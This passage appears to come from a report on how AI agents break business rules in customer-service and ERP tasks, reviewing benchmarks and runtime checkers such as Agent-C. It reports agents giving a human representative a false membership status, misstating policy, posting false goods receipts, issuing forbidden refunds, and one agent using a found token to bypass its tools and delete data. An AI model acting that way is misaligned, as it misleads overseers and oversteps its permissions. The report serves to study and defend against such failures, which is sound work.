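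In another run, a customer claimed to be a Gold member, but GPT-5's lookup showed that her membership was "regular". GPT-5 then transferred her to a human representative with a summary that called her a Gold member. The database was unchanged, as the task required, but the representative might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

### How far to trust the 27–78%

GPT-5 had the lowest rate of corrupt success of the agents tested, but it was also the judge. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. They also confirmed 89.3% of a separate sample of 150 judgments, so most of the flagged violations were probably real. But these reviews appear to cover only violations the judge had reported, so they don't measure how many it missed. If GPT-5 missed more violations in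 its own runs than in those of other agents, that would account for part of its lead.

A few violations came from the test itself. The simulated customer ends a conversation with a stop marker, and sometimes it put the marker in the same message as a final "yes, go ahead". The agent then had no turn left in which to act. Cao and colleagues attribute some of these missing calls to the simulator, but they blame Mistral-Large-3 for one that seems to have the same cause. (That agent had also quoted the price for one passenger as the price for three, so the run was corrupt either way.)

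Many of the violations concern what the agent said. Misstatements of policy or data made up about 35% of GPT-5's confirmed airline violations, 65% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 55% of Mistral-Large-3's. None of the six checks tests the order of actions separately, so the 27–78% range is not a rate of sequencing failures.

The strict pass rule, which requires a run to pass all six checks, also raises the figure. In retail, GPT-5 passed the individual checks in 91%, 83%, 99%, 97%, 98% and 98% of its runs. If violations of different checks were independent, it would pass all six in about 70% of runs. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats every violation as equally serious. A wrong baggage allowance disqualifies a run just as a charge three times the agreed amount does.

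### How the choice of rules changes the rate

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found an even higher rate with a longer list of rules. Their tool, AgentPex, uses GPT-5 mini to extract rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and then check the agent's traces against them. For one airline run, it extracted 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order and combination of steps. They tested AgentPex on 424 traces from τ²-bench.

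Of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet traces with a perfect τ²-bench score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. However, of the 723 violations AgentPex found across all 140 Claude traces, including the failed ones, 449 were of the same mild kind. The agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but a customer would hardly notice.

That habit appeared in 128 of the 140 traces, so it probably accounts for much of the 83%. GPT-4.1 broke the same rule 29 times. o4-mini never broke it, but it was the only model that changed accounts without the required identity check, which it did seven times. Those seven violations should worry a firm more than Claude's 449.

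The counts have other problems. AgentPex can turn one sentence in the instructions into two rules and penalise the agent twice for the same act. It also compares each run with a plan it generated itself. In one successful run, it penalised the agent for skipping a step in that plan, which was to read the bookings again after cancelling them.

Three studies show how much the share of successes with a violation can vary:

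| Runs | Rules checked | Successful runs with a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retail runs in the PrefixGuard study by Huang and colleagues | Five specific rules | 8 |
| GPT-5, in the study by Cao and colleagues | Six broad checks | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the study by Sharma and colleagues | Rules extracted from the instructions, plus a predicted plan | 83 |

The models and tasks also differ, so the rules don't explain the whole gap. But a percentage of corrupt successes means little without the list of rules used to identify them.

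Checking the trace also can't replace checking the records, because an agent can follow every visible rule and still leave the wrong data in the database. Sharma and colleagues tested how well the score for the output rules separated failed runs from successful ones. A randomly chosen failed run scored lower than a randomly chosen successful run about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At one suggested cut-off, the score flagged only 48% of failed runs.

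### Successes that follow a rejected call

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedural check that needs no language model judge. A program replays the agent's tool calls in order and finds the first one that the system could not execute, for example because an argument has the wrong type or the record doesn't exist. The calls don't have to match a reference solution. In one example, an agent tries to delete a contact using a phone number instead of the contact's ID. The system rejects the call, and the agent then looks up the ID and deletes the right contact. The check finds an error at step 1, even though the end state is correct.

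Let q be the share of runs in which every call was executable, s the success rate in those runs, and r the success rate in the others. The overall success rate is then:

success = q × s + (1 − q) × r

In the most extreme case, Llama-4 Maverick attempted 200 multi-step tasks while following a plan that nobody had checked. Only 10 runs had no invalid calls, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 (about 73%) succeeded. The overall success rate was 74%, but about 93% of the successful runs included an invalid call.

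A stronger model produced almost the opposite result. GPT-5.4, working without an advance plan, attempted 164 airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench. It made only executable calls in 95% of its runs but succeeded in just 43%. Only two of its roughly 70 successful runs included an invalid call.

Rejected calls are usually much less serious than the violations Cao and colleagues describe. The check also misses errors that the software accepts, such as an early payment where the ERP system allows one. Rezaeian and colleagues acknowledge that an executable run can still be semantically wrong or unsafe.

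### When doing nothing passes

Comparing end states can also reward an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that such an agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the figure Rana and Ivanov cite, and 6% of its retail tasks. In many airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse, but if the task requires no particular text in the reply, leaving the database unchanged is enough to pass.

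Several real models scored lower than the do-nothing agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 30% for GPT-5 and 16% for GPT-4.1 on 50 airline tasks, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 therefore passed only 8 tasks. If the do-nothing agent was tested on the same 50, GPT-4.1 must have failed at least 11 of the 19 that agent passed, presumably by changing records it should have left alone.

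Tasks that end in a refusal also help to explain corrupt success. The customer with the false Gold membership and the one who received a price for one passenger instead of three were both in such tasks. In each, checking the database could confirm only that the agent had made no forbidden change, not how it had treated the customer.

An end-state check can also fail an agent that did its job properly. In one of the tasks Cao and colleagues examined, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel or change her ticket, but the policy allowed neither. GPT-5 refused and offered a new booking, which the policy permits. She accepted, but the stop marker ended the conversation before the agent could make the booking. The run scored 1 because the database was unchanged, but it would have scored 0 if the agent had had one more turn to make the booking.

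Some answer keys are wrong. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, and Princeton offers a version with only the other 26. Princeton says it excluded some tasks because their answer keys required the agent to cancel flights when the policy prohibited it, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Sierra included many fixes from users when it released τ³-bench in March 2026, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

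Better test design can remove some of these flaws. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the answer key accept every end state a correct run could produce, that the checker also look at records the task should not affect, and that trivial changes not be enough to pass. They also recommend reporting how a trivial agent scores. ERP-Bench grades by end state and gives a score of zero for doing nothing, so this kind of grading doesn't have to reward inaction.

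### Which business rules the final records can show

A firm can check a rule against the final records if breaking the rule would leave different data in them. The clearest cases are rules about dates and links between records. The firm needs the trace to check rules about what the agent read, said or was told.

| Business rule | Can the final records show a breach? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
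| Parts arrive before production starts | Yes | Delivery and production dates |
| A purchase order names the sales order it serves | Yes | The link between the two records |
| The firm pays each invoice only once | Yes | All payments, including reversed ones |
| The agent leaves unrelated records alone | Yes | A comparison of the whole database before and after |
| Payment follows the goods receipt | Usually | Creation times that the agent can't edit |
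| An order follows its approval | Only if the system stores approvals | The approver's identity and the time of approval |
| The agent looks for a refurbished laptop before buying a new one | Usually not | The search calls in the trace |
| The manager agrees to the actual price | Usually not | The messages between the agent and the manager |
| The agent reports its work truthfully | No | The agent's messages, compared with the tool results |
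| The instruction to pay comes from the firm, not from text in an invoice | No | Everything the agent read before it paid |

An auditor can check the rule prec(receive, pay) from the final records by comparing creation times, but only if the system sets those times. An agent that can enter a receipt date itself can make a late receipt look early. Firms can make other rules checkable from the records too. If the ERP system stores who approved an order, when and at what price, an auditor can detect a missing or outdated approval without reading the trace.

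Even a reliable creation time shows only when someone made an entry, not whether the entry is true. GLM-5.1's false receipts in ERP-Bench can be detected only by comparing them with other evidence, such as the suppliers' delivery times. If an agent at Fabrikam entered a false receipt on a day when the machines could have arrived, neither the dates nor the links would look wrong. But the trace would show that the agent had no delivery note or message from the warehouse to base the receipt on, and a worker could confirm that the receipt was false by counting the machines.

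## Why do agents make these mistakes, and does better information help?

An agent that pays Contoso before the machines arrive may never have seen the rule that requires a receipt before payment. It may also have read the rule forty steps earlier and failed to apply it, or assumed that a receipt existed without checking. These causes need different remedies. Providing the written rule helps an agent that never saw it, but does much less for one that lost track of it among hundreds of other facts.

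### What API descriptions leave out

SAP publishes a machine-readable description of each of its services. The description lists the collections of records, their fields and the links between them, but as Khan and Farea point out, it doesn't give the order in which a business uses them. A programmer can ask a colleague or look at a process diagram, but an agent that has only the description must rely on what its model learned in training.

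Searching for services makes this worse. A typical SAP S/4HANA system has hundreds of services, so an agent usually searches for those closest in meaning to the request. This works for steps the request mentions but can miss the others. For example, the collection for goods receipts is called MaterialDocumentHeader, and a search for "purchase order" may never return it.

The information an agent receives can also leave out valid codes. The codes for purchase order types are in a separate list, so an agent that has seen only a summary of the service may enter NORMAL instead of NB for a standard order.

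NORMAL is an illustration, but the agents in their tests invented similar codes. They entered EX WORKS instead of EXW for a delivery term, RET instead of RE for a return, and IV instead of F2 for an invoice. The most common wrong code was NB, which agents entered 19 times as the type of a sales order. They had apparently learned a real SAP code and used it in the wrong place.

### A direct test with SAP services

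Khan and Farea then supplied the missing information by combining the descriptions of 42 services with 14 process diagrams in BPMN, a standard notation for flow charts of business tasks. They also wrote 45 links by hand between the tasks and the records each task uses. Their search first finds the collections closest to the request, then follows the diagrams to the collections that later tasks need. If a request mentions only the purchase order, the search can still find the goods receipt.

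For each collection, the agent received the required fields, valid codes, links to other records and the collection's place in the process. A baseline agent received only the names of collections, services and fields. Both agents used Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model, and attempted each of 81 multi-step requests three times.

| Measure | Names only | Full description |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 10.3% | 38.7% |
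| Runs in which the agent never read or wrote a record | 173 of 243 | 78 of 243 |
| Runs completed when the search had found every collection needed | 17.5% | 48.9% |

This is strong evidence that fuller descriptions help, but weaker evidence about the effect of order, because the full description added fields, codes, links and order all at once. Completion rose most, from 10.0% to 51.7%, in the 20 of 81 requests where the agent had to follow links between records. SAP's own descriptions already contain those links. In the 58 requests that followed a business process, completion rose from 10.3% to 31.6%.

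A separate test of the search better isolates the effect of order. On 74 requests that share few words with their later steps, the process diagrams raised the share of needed collections among the top three results from 67.5% to 73.2%. The gain disappeared when Khan and Farea removed either the order of the tasks or the links to the records. They consider the direction of the effect consistent but its size unconfirmed, because the result misses the stricter threshold for running two tests.

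They also wrote 56 requests that each imply a code without naming it, such as "a standard purchase order". For these requests, they added a third agent, which received the lists of valid codes as plain text alongside the names. They ran each agent 168 times.

| Information | Runs that tried to create a record | Of these, runs with an invalid call | Invented codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 127 | 100 (79%) | 60 |
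| Names and lists of valid codes | 128 | 59 (46%) | 0 |
| Full description | 101 | 3 (3%) | 0 |

Agents that had the lists of codes stopped inventing codes, so they had made them up for lack of information. But they still made invalid calls in 46% of the runs in which they tried to create a record, mostly by using fields that don't exist. The lists don't show which fields a record has or where they belong. Even when agents had the full description, three invalid calls remained, and in two of them the agent put a field for the whole sales order on one of its lines.

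The agent with the full description replied in text without calling any tool in 45 of its 168 runs, compared with 19 runs for the agent that had only names. Some of the improvement could therefore come from not attempting the harder requests.

### Why most of those tasks still failed

The mock SAP server checked each call against the same fields and codes given to the agent with the full description, so that agent could hardly make an invalid call if it copied them correctly. A call counted as invalid only if it used a collection, field or code that doesn't exist. A goods receipt posted before its purchase order could pass, so the 3% doesn't measure ordering errors.

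The process information was also incomplete, because Khan and Farea kept the order of the tasks but ignored the points where a process branches. Without branches, a diagram of the office hardware manual from the study by Anand and colleagues would show the tasks of fetching a laptop and buying one, but not the conditions for each. It would also leave out the hidden business rules that run when a record changes.

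Someone also has to write the links. One researcher rewrote the links for ten tasks in 205 minutes, which suggests about two working days for all 41 linked tasks. A language model could speed this up. One model proposed 53 links, including 42 of the 45 the researchers had written, but a person would still have to remove the wrong ones and notice the missing three.

Even with this help, the agent failed in 61.3% of runs. The search had missed something in 57 of the 149 failures, so the other 92 had another cause. In an earlier test, Khan and Farea gave both agents the correct specification for each of 26 requests. The agent from the full-description system completed 25.6% of runs and the baseline agent 35.9%, so missing information can't explain most of those failures.

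The baseline had also done better on the same 26 requests with the ordinary search, scoring 29.5% against 19.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that a wrong first search result leads to the wrong process diagram, which adds more irrelevant steps. Khan and Farea base their conclusions on the larger test. A stronger model might use the full description better than this fairly small one, or might need it less.

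### Failing with the right information

An agent can have everything it needs and still get a simple operation wrong. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, studied 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 in five test environments. They labelled the earliest step that went wrong and affected the outcome, so an agent that looked up the wrong record and then changed it would count as having failed at the lookup. For GPT-4.1, the counts were:

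| Domain | Failed tasks, of 30 | Did not gather the information | Had the information but misused it | Ran out of turns or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 12 | 2 (17%) | 8 (67%) | 2 (17%) |
| Retail | 11 | 0 | 6 (55%) | 5 (45%) |
| File system | 13 | 4 (31%) | 9 (69%) | 0 |
| Customer relationship management | 6 | 0 | 1 (17%) | 5 (83%) |
| Medical records | 11 | 10 (91%) | 1 (9%) | 0 |

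The percentages here are calculated from the counts. The paper's text gives different shares for some domains. For example, it gives 88% for misused information in retail, which is inconsistent with the 45% it gives for running out of turns.

The main cause of failure depended heavily on the tools. The medical system returned only part of a patient's history by default, and agents often treated that part as the full history. In customer relationship management, one search returned more than 200 cases. To calculate an average, the agent had to copy them all out as input for the next tool, which used up its allowance of 20,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Failures like this depend partly on the token limit the researchers set.

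It is harder to explain why agents misused information, because they failed at operations as simple as comparing prices, sorting times and calculating averages. When Song and colleagues gave the models only the figures needed for a failed operation, the models consistently got it right. The same was true of the airline's rules. The researchers conclude that surrounding text, such as instructions and earlier tool results, distracts the model.

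Distraction is a plausible explanation, but the isolated question is also easier because it specifies which operation to perform and on which figures, which an agent in the middle of a task has to work out. Gradually adding irrelevant text to the isolated question would help distinguish the two explanations.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) gives a clearer example of distraction. Roig read 900 runs by Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1 on ten tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. In one task, the agent had to calculate revenue from a database that included irrelevant tables. The order amount already contained the revenue, but in 10 of 30 runs DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three models, multiplied it by a base price from an irrelevant product table. The other two models made the same mistake. An agent at Fabrikam would do something similar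 if it multiplied Contoso's invoice total of 40,500 by the unit price.

Long runs create the opposite problem, in which the agent loses relevant information. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes how software that summarises earlier messages to save space can drop a safety rule from the start of the run. The summary keeps what seems useful for the current work, so it may leave out a rule about payments if no invoice has arrived yet.

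### Guessing instead of looking up

In many of Roig's runs, the agent could have found the missing information with one tool call. Granite 4 Small usually began database tasks by querying tables whose names it had guessed, such as "orders" when the real name was "enterprise_orders", even though it had a tool that listed every table.

A wrong table name produces an error, which often led Granite to look up the right name, but a wrong value may not produce one. When Granite filtered for the region "SW" without checking which region codes the database used, it got no results and reported zero as the answer. DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes replaced a missing company with one that had a similar name, although the correct answer was zero. At Fabrikam, such a substitution could send an order to the wrong supplier.

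Clearer instructions helped a great deal. With an instruction to start with the tool that shows the database structure, Granite succeeded 30 times out of 30, up from 13. DeepSeek's average on a harder database task rose from 52.9% to 87.5% with a similar hint. That hint also included a rule to answer zero if a company was missing, so part of the gain came from the rule and not from looking things up.

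Whether agents checked the data also varied with the task. In one database task, DeepSeek checked which region codes existed in 27 of 30 runs. In a spreadsheet task that required the same care, it failed in 10 of 30 runs, each time after reading only the first few lines of the files. An agent that checks supplier codes in a firm's ERP system therefore might not check them in a spreadsheet.

Training seems to matter as well. DeepSeek V3 scored 59.4% on the full benchmark, while V3.1, which has the same architecture, scored 92.2%. Roig attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts. He acknowledges that developers keep their training methods secret, so this explanation is a guess.

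### Failing to recover

Roig concludes that the three models differed more in how well they recovered from errors than in how well they avoided them. In one run, Granite left out a closing bracket in a tool call, received an error message and failed in all 19 further attempts. Maverick recovered better in a spreadsheet task, where it made and then corrected a mistake in 21 of its 22 successful runs. Typically, it guessed the wrong column name, got an average age of 0.0, identified this as impossible and looked up the right name.

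This is a judgement from reading traces, not a statistical result. It covers only three models, none of which reasoned at length before acting. Roig works for Kamiwaza, the company behind the benchmark.

Tests on newer models support the point. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), agents tried the same tool again after their first failed call in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. Retrying makes sense if the fault is temporary but is useless if the tool no longer works. Switching tools did not guarantee success either, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash switched often but had only middling accuracy. Agents often recovered once they knew what kind of fault they faced. In the tests by Li, Ko and colleagues, the even newer Claude Opus 5 also failed mostly by getting stuck.

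Developers try to help agents recover by adding advice to error messages. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a plug-in for Google's agent software that retries a failed tool up to three times, with guidance for the model. This could help an agent correct a field name, but retrying a payment that timed out is dangerous. The paper also cites a test in which agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials. Some of those repeated calls may have been legitimate, such as calls to look up three different invoices.

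If the software accepts a wrong action, the agent gets no error message. *The Horizon Gap* reports that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and can make it worse. In one comparison it cites, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the most accurate model corrected only 16.7%, possibly because a strong model's remaining errors are harder to find. The comparison covered only three models and tested them only on reasoning problems, but it suggests that better models won't necessarily detect their own false goods receipts.

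Noticing an error and repairing it are different skills, and a firm can test them separately. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) has agents resume their own failed runs without warning, and records both whether they recognise the problem and whether they finish the task.

Telling an agent more about an error can also change its behaviour in unexpected ways. In an example from *SecondChance* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol was told where its error was, and it fixed and reported the error in 14 calls. When it received a repair plan instead, it asked for permission first and needed 18 calls, although the test required it to report the fix without asking. One example can't show that plans are worse, and a firm might prefer an agent that asks before it changes a payment.

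### Small errors over many steps

Errors add up over an agent's steps much as they do over ERP-Bench's checks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the simplest calculation. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the run, the probability that it completes t steps is:

success = pᵗ

An agent that gets 98% of its steps right has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of completing 30 steps without an error. If p is the accuracy per step, the chance of success falls to a level s after ln(s) / ln(p) steps. It falls to 50% after about 34 steps at 98% accuracy, and after about 69 steps at 99%.

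| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 1% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of error, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Neither assumption is true of real agents, so the result can be too high or too low.

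An estimate of an agent's reliability based on its first few steps will be too high if accuracy falls during the run. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up one at a time. The models had all the information they needed and no decisions to make. Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first step, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors.

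The researchers then edited the history that the models saw. The more wrong answers it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. A mistake can therefore lead to others even when the later steps don't depend on it. Larger models also showed this effect, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. Many current agents reason in this way, so the effect may now be smaller. Adding up numbers is also much simpler than making a purchase, although the researchers found the same effect in more realistic tests, including online shopping.

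The 55% figure is too low if the agent corrects some of its mistakes. An agent that makes an error in 2% of its steps but corrects half of them in time has a 74% chance of success over 30 steps, the same as an agent that makes errors in 1% of its steps and corrects none.

It is also too low if errors cluster. Suppose an agent makes 60 errors across 100 runs of 30 steps each, so that 2% of steps are wrong. Scattered at random, those errors would spoil about 45 runs, but if they all fell in the same ten runs, the other 90 would be error-free. *The Horizon Gap* describes a similar pattern in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly off course and rarely recovered. A firm using such an agent would see good results on average, with occasional severe failures.

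The number of steps also matters less than what they involve. GPT-5 could perform more than 2,100 of the additions in one go with at least 80% accuracy, far more steps than a typical ERP-Bench task needs. But steps in an ERP system can reserve stock or change the status of an order, which additions can't do. The only reliable way to learn how often an agent completes a 30-step purchase is to run the whole purchase many times.

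### Changing the tools instead of the model

Song and colleagues left the models and their instructions alone and changed what the tools returned:

- A tool that returns part of a patient's records also reports how many records there are in total.
- The command for moving to another folder confirms the new location and lists its contents.
- A product search also returns the products sorted by price.
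- A booking lookup reports whether the airline's rules allow the customer to change it.
- A customer lookup also returns the customer's orders, which saves a call.

The researchers also made some tools reject forbidden changes, so the results don't measure the effect of information alone. Success rates rose by an average of 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the domain. The gain was 11.8 points on the tasks whose failures they had studied and 7.0 points on new ones. The gain on new tasks is the better guide to what a firm could expect, although all three models are from 2025 and stronger ones may gain less.

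The changes often cut costs too, by 7% to 18% on average depending on the model, because agents needed fewer turns. But medical tasks became about 30% more expensive, since agents now read the records they had missed. GPT-4.1's ten failures to gather medical information disappeared, but four tasks now failed because the agent ran out of turns or tokens.

Fabrikam could make a similar change by having the purchase order lookup return "5 ordered, 0 received, payment not yet allowed". The agent would no longer have to remember the payment rule or work out whether it applied. However, someone at Fabrikam would have to write the rule behind the message correctly, and the agent could still ignore the message.

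GPT-4.1 failed three airline tasks by misapplying the airline's rules before the changes and three after, which is a reason for caution. Since the tools now rejected forbidden actions, the remaining failures may have been cases where the agent told a customer that the rules prohibited something they allowed.

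## Can a wrong action be stopped before it takes effect?

Ordinary software can block a wrong action by checking each tool call before carrying it out and refusing any call that fails. This check doesn't depend on the model following instructions. A message such as "payment not yet allowed" or a rule in the agent's instructions gives weaker protection, because the model can still call the payment tool after reading it.

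Agents often break rules that are written in their instructions. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, the instructions for a shop's agent allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. When a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it. Better wording may not help much. In *SIGIL*, Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026) used an automatic optimiser to reword written procedures so that GPT-4o would follow them more closely. After 45 trials, the share of requirements it met had risen only from 32.6% to 37.2%.

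A check can stop only the actions that pass through it. The agent at PocketOS found a token and sent its request straight to Railway's API, so a check on its usual tools would not have stopped the deletion. To prevent a similar bypass, Fabrikam would have to keep the ERP system's credentials away from the agent or put the check in the ERP system itself.

### Validation and permissions

The simplest check is parameter validation. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* introduces a system called Agent-C, which first tests whether each value has the right type, such as text or a whole number. This catches a quantity of "five" but not a quantity of 50. To limit the value itself, a firm can use one of Agent-C's predicates (building blocks for rules), named Forall:

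```
Forall(create_order(quantity = q), q <= 10)
```

This rule blocks an order for fifty machines, but it also blocks a legitimate order for twelve and allows an order for ten when the manager wanted five. Comparing the quantity with the approved request would be better.

Permissions limit which tools an agent can use and which records it can use them on. In ERP-Bench, GLM-5.1 recorded parts as received before they could have arrived. Read-only access to goods receipts would have prevented this.

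Limits on which records an agent can access matter just as much. In one Agent-C test, a customer identified herself correctly and then asked to return a laptop from somebody else's order. AgentSpec, an older rule checker, let the agent look up the order. Agent-C checked whether the order belonged to the customer and blocked the lookup.

Permissions also depend on the software correctly identifying the caller. Forrester's *Agentic ERP Won’t Scale Until CIOs Control The Proof, The Price* gives the example of BodySnatcher, a vulnerability in ServiceNow. Broken authentication of agents could have let an attacker impersonate a privileged user, and the system would then have applied that user's permissions.

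### Separate identities and human approval

Segregation of duties means that no single identity can both create an order and release its payment. At Fabrikam, one agent could have a login for ordering and another agent a login for payments, while a warehouse worker posts the receipts. The ordering agent could still misunderstand a request and place a wrong order, but it could not also confirm the delivery or pay for it.

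Separate logins don't guarantee that two agents will judge independently. If both run on the same model and read the same invoice, they may make the same mistake or follow the same instruction planted in it. The worker who counts the machines is a better safeguard because the count doesn't depend on the invoice. Splitting the work also requires handoffs, which agents in EntCollabBench often skipped.

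The ERP system is the best place to enforce this separation. Agent-C could stop an agent from ordering and paying in the same run, but it starts each run with an empty list of calls. If the agent orders on Monday and pays in a new run on Thursday, Agent-C has no record of Monday's call. A permission in the ERP system is tied to the agent's login, so it still applies on Thursday.

Relying on the agent to report human approval has a similar weakness. Some actions in the Agent-C tests require the customer's confirmation, which the agent records by calling action_confirmed, a tool with no other function. The check therefore shows only that the agent called the tool, even if the customer never agreed. At Fabrikam, the manager should approve the order in the ERP system with their own login, and the check should compare the approved supplier, quantity and price with those in the agent's tool call.

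Reviewers may also approve too readily, a weakness that Microsoft's red team consistently exploited. The workload probably makes this worse. If an agent proposes 1,000 payments a month and each review takes two minutes, a person needs about 33 hours to review them all. If the three-way match clears 950 of them, the other 50 take less than two hours. This works only if the incorrect payments are among those 50, so the match needs accurate receipts.

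A firm could also use a risk predictor like PrefixGuard to choose which runs a person reviews. Its false alarms make it less suitable for blocking calls automatically. A delay like the one Railway added to deletions gives people time to cancel actions that are hard to judge in advance.

Forrester recommends setting an agent's level of autonomy separately for each class of transaction. Firms can expand their use of advice-only agents now, but should require full traceability before agents act under supervision. They should delay autonomous action until they can show who handles exceptions, produce audit evidence and reverse what the agent did. For each action, the firm needs to know who approved it, which identity carried it out, what data it used and who is responsible for the result.

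This is an analyst's opinion, not a test result, but it fits how ERP products work, since the approval process in Dynamics 365 and the three-way match in Odoo are optional. A firm that gives an agent access without turning on these controls may have fewer checks than it assumes.

### How Agent-C enforces order

Agent-C checks each proposed call against the calls the agent has already made. Besides Forall, its main predicates for order are Before and Seq:

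| Predicate | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forall(P, c) | Every call to P meets condition c. | No order is for more than ten machines. |
| Before(P, c₁, Q, c₂) | Every call to P that meets c₁ follows a call to Q that meets c₂. | Every payment follows a lookup of the receipt. |
| Seq(P, c₁, Q, c₂) | The run contains a call to P and a later call to Q that meet the conditions. | The agent enters an invoice and later pays it. |

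Before adds conditions to the precedence rule prec and names the later call first. A run with no payments satisfies the Before rule in the table but not the Seq rule. Developers can also negate Seq to forbid a combination, such as two payments for the same order.

For Fabrikam, "pay only after a matching receipt" could look like this:

```
before(
  pay_invoice(order_id=o1, amount=a), True,
  r:get_receipt(order_id=o2),
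  o1 == o2 &&
  output(r) != "Error: no receipt" &&
  state(receipt_covers(o1, a)) == true
)
```

"True" means the rule covers every payment. The agent must already have looked up a receipt for the same order, and the lookup must have found one. The last condition uses receipt_covers, a read-only function that Fabrikam's developers would write. It checks the current ERP records and returns true if the goods received justify the amount. If only three of the five machines had arrived, a receipt would exist but would not justify the full payment.

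Agent-C translates the rules and the list of calls so far, including the proposed one, into logic and gives them to a solver. It allows the proposed call if the rules and the list are satisfiable together, meaning at least one continuation of the run would obey every rule.

Suppose Contoso's invoice for 40,500 has arrived but the machines have not:

1. The agent proposes pay_invoice for order PO17 and an amount of 40,500.
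2. Agent-C confirms that the order ID is text and the amount is a number.
3. It runs receipt_covers, which returns false.
4. It adds the payment to the list and runs the solver. No continuation can satisfy the rule, because the agent has not looked up a receipt and no later call can change that. Agent-C discards the payment before the ERP system receives it.
5. The agent calls get_receipt for PO17 instead. No rule forbids this, so the call goes through and returns "Error: no receipt".
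6. If the agent proposes the payment again, the solver rejects it again. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the agent's context. The agent can then report that the payment has to wait.

In the tests, Qwen3-8B recovered from a similar block. It tried to open an order before identifying the customer, and Agent-C rejected the call. Qwen3-8B then looked up the customer by name and postcode and completed the exchange.

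The Fabrikam rule doesn't by itself prevent a second payment, because the lookup would come before both payments. Forbidding two payments for one order would fix that, but it would also block a legitimate second payment when an order arrives in two deliveries. It would be better for receipt_covers to subtract what Fabrikam has already paid.

### Why Agent-C can't enforce future steps

Agent-C can reject a call that comes too early, but it can't make the agent perform a call it has left out. It has a predicate named After for rules like resp(invoice, pay), but the solver can always find a valid continuation during the run, so these rules don't block any calls. Agent-C detects the missing payment only when the agent tries to finish. It then marks the run as ending in an error, but it doesn't make the payment.

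Rules also can't depend on results that don't exist yet. Agent-C can require that an earlier lookup succeeded before it allows a payment, but it can't require that the payment itself will succeed.

Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the data. In an ERP system, however, a colleague might cancel the receipt after receipt_covers returns true but before the payment goes through. To be safe, the ERP system would have to repeat the check in the same transaction that posts the payment.

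### What Agent-C achieved

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* tested Agent-C on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and added 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which a customer tries to get the agent to do something forbidden. With Agent-C, every run followed the rules and no adversarial task caused harm. For Agent-C, the table therefore reports only tasks completed within the rules.

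| Model and domain | Followed the rules, without Agent-C (%) | Completed within the rules, without Agent-C (%) | Completed within the rules, with Agent-C (%) | Harm in adversarial tasks, without Agent-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 | 25.5 | 53.3 | 13.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 11.8 |
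| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 | 5.9 |

Agent-C achieves perfect compliance because it blocks any call that breaks the rules it has, so the completion figures are more informative. Blocking calls did not stop the agents from finishing their work, and it greatly raised Qwen3-32B's completion rate. But stronger models gained only a few points and still failed more than half the airline tasks, so agents can follow every rule without doing what the customer wanted.

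Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 without it, an increase of 44%. The paper gives no times for Claude or GPT-5. Agent-C can regenerate part of a rejected call with an open model, but it has to request a whole new call from Claude or GPT-5 because their providers don't expose the necessary probabilities. With Qwen3-8B, requesting whole new calls took 31% to 68% more input tokens than regenerating parts of them.

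### Halting, blocking or warning

*AgentLTL* also checks calls against rules before they run, and it compares different responses to a violation. Its tests use six types of constraint:

| Type | What it checks | Weight |
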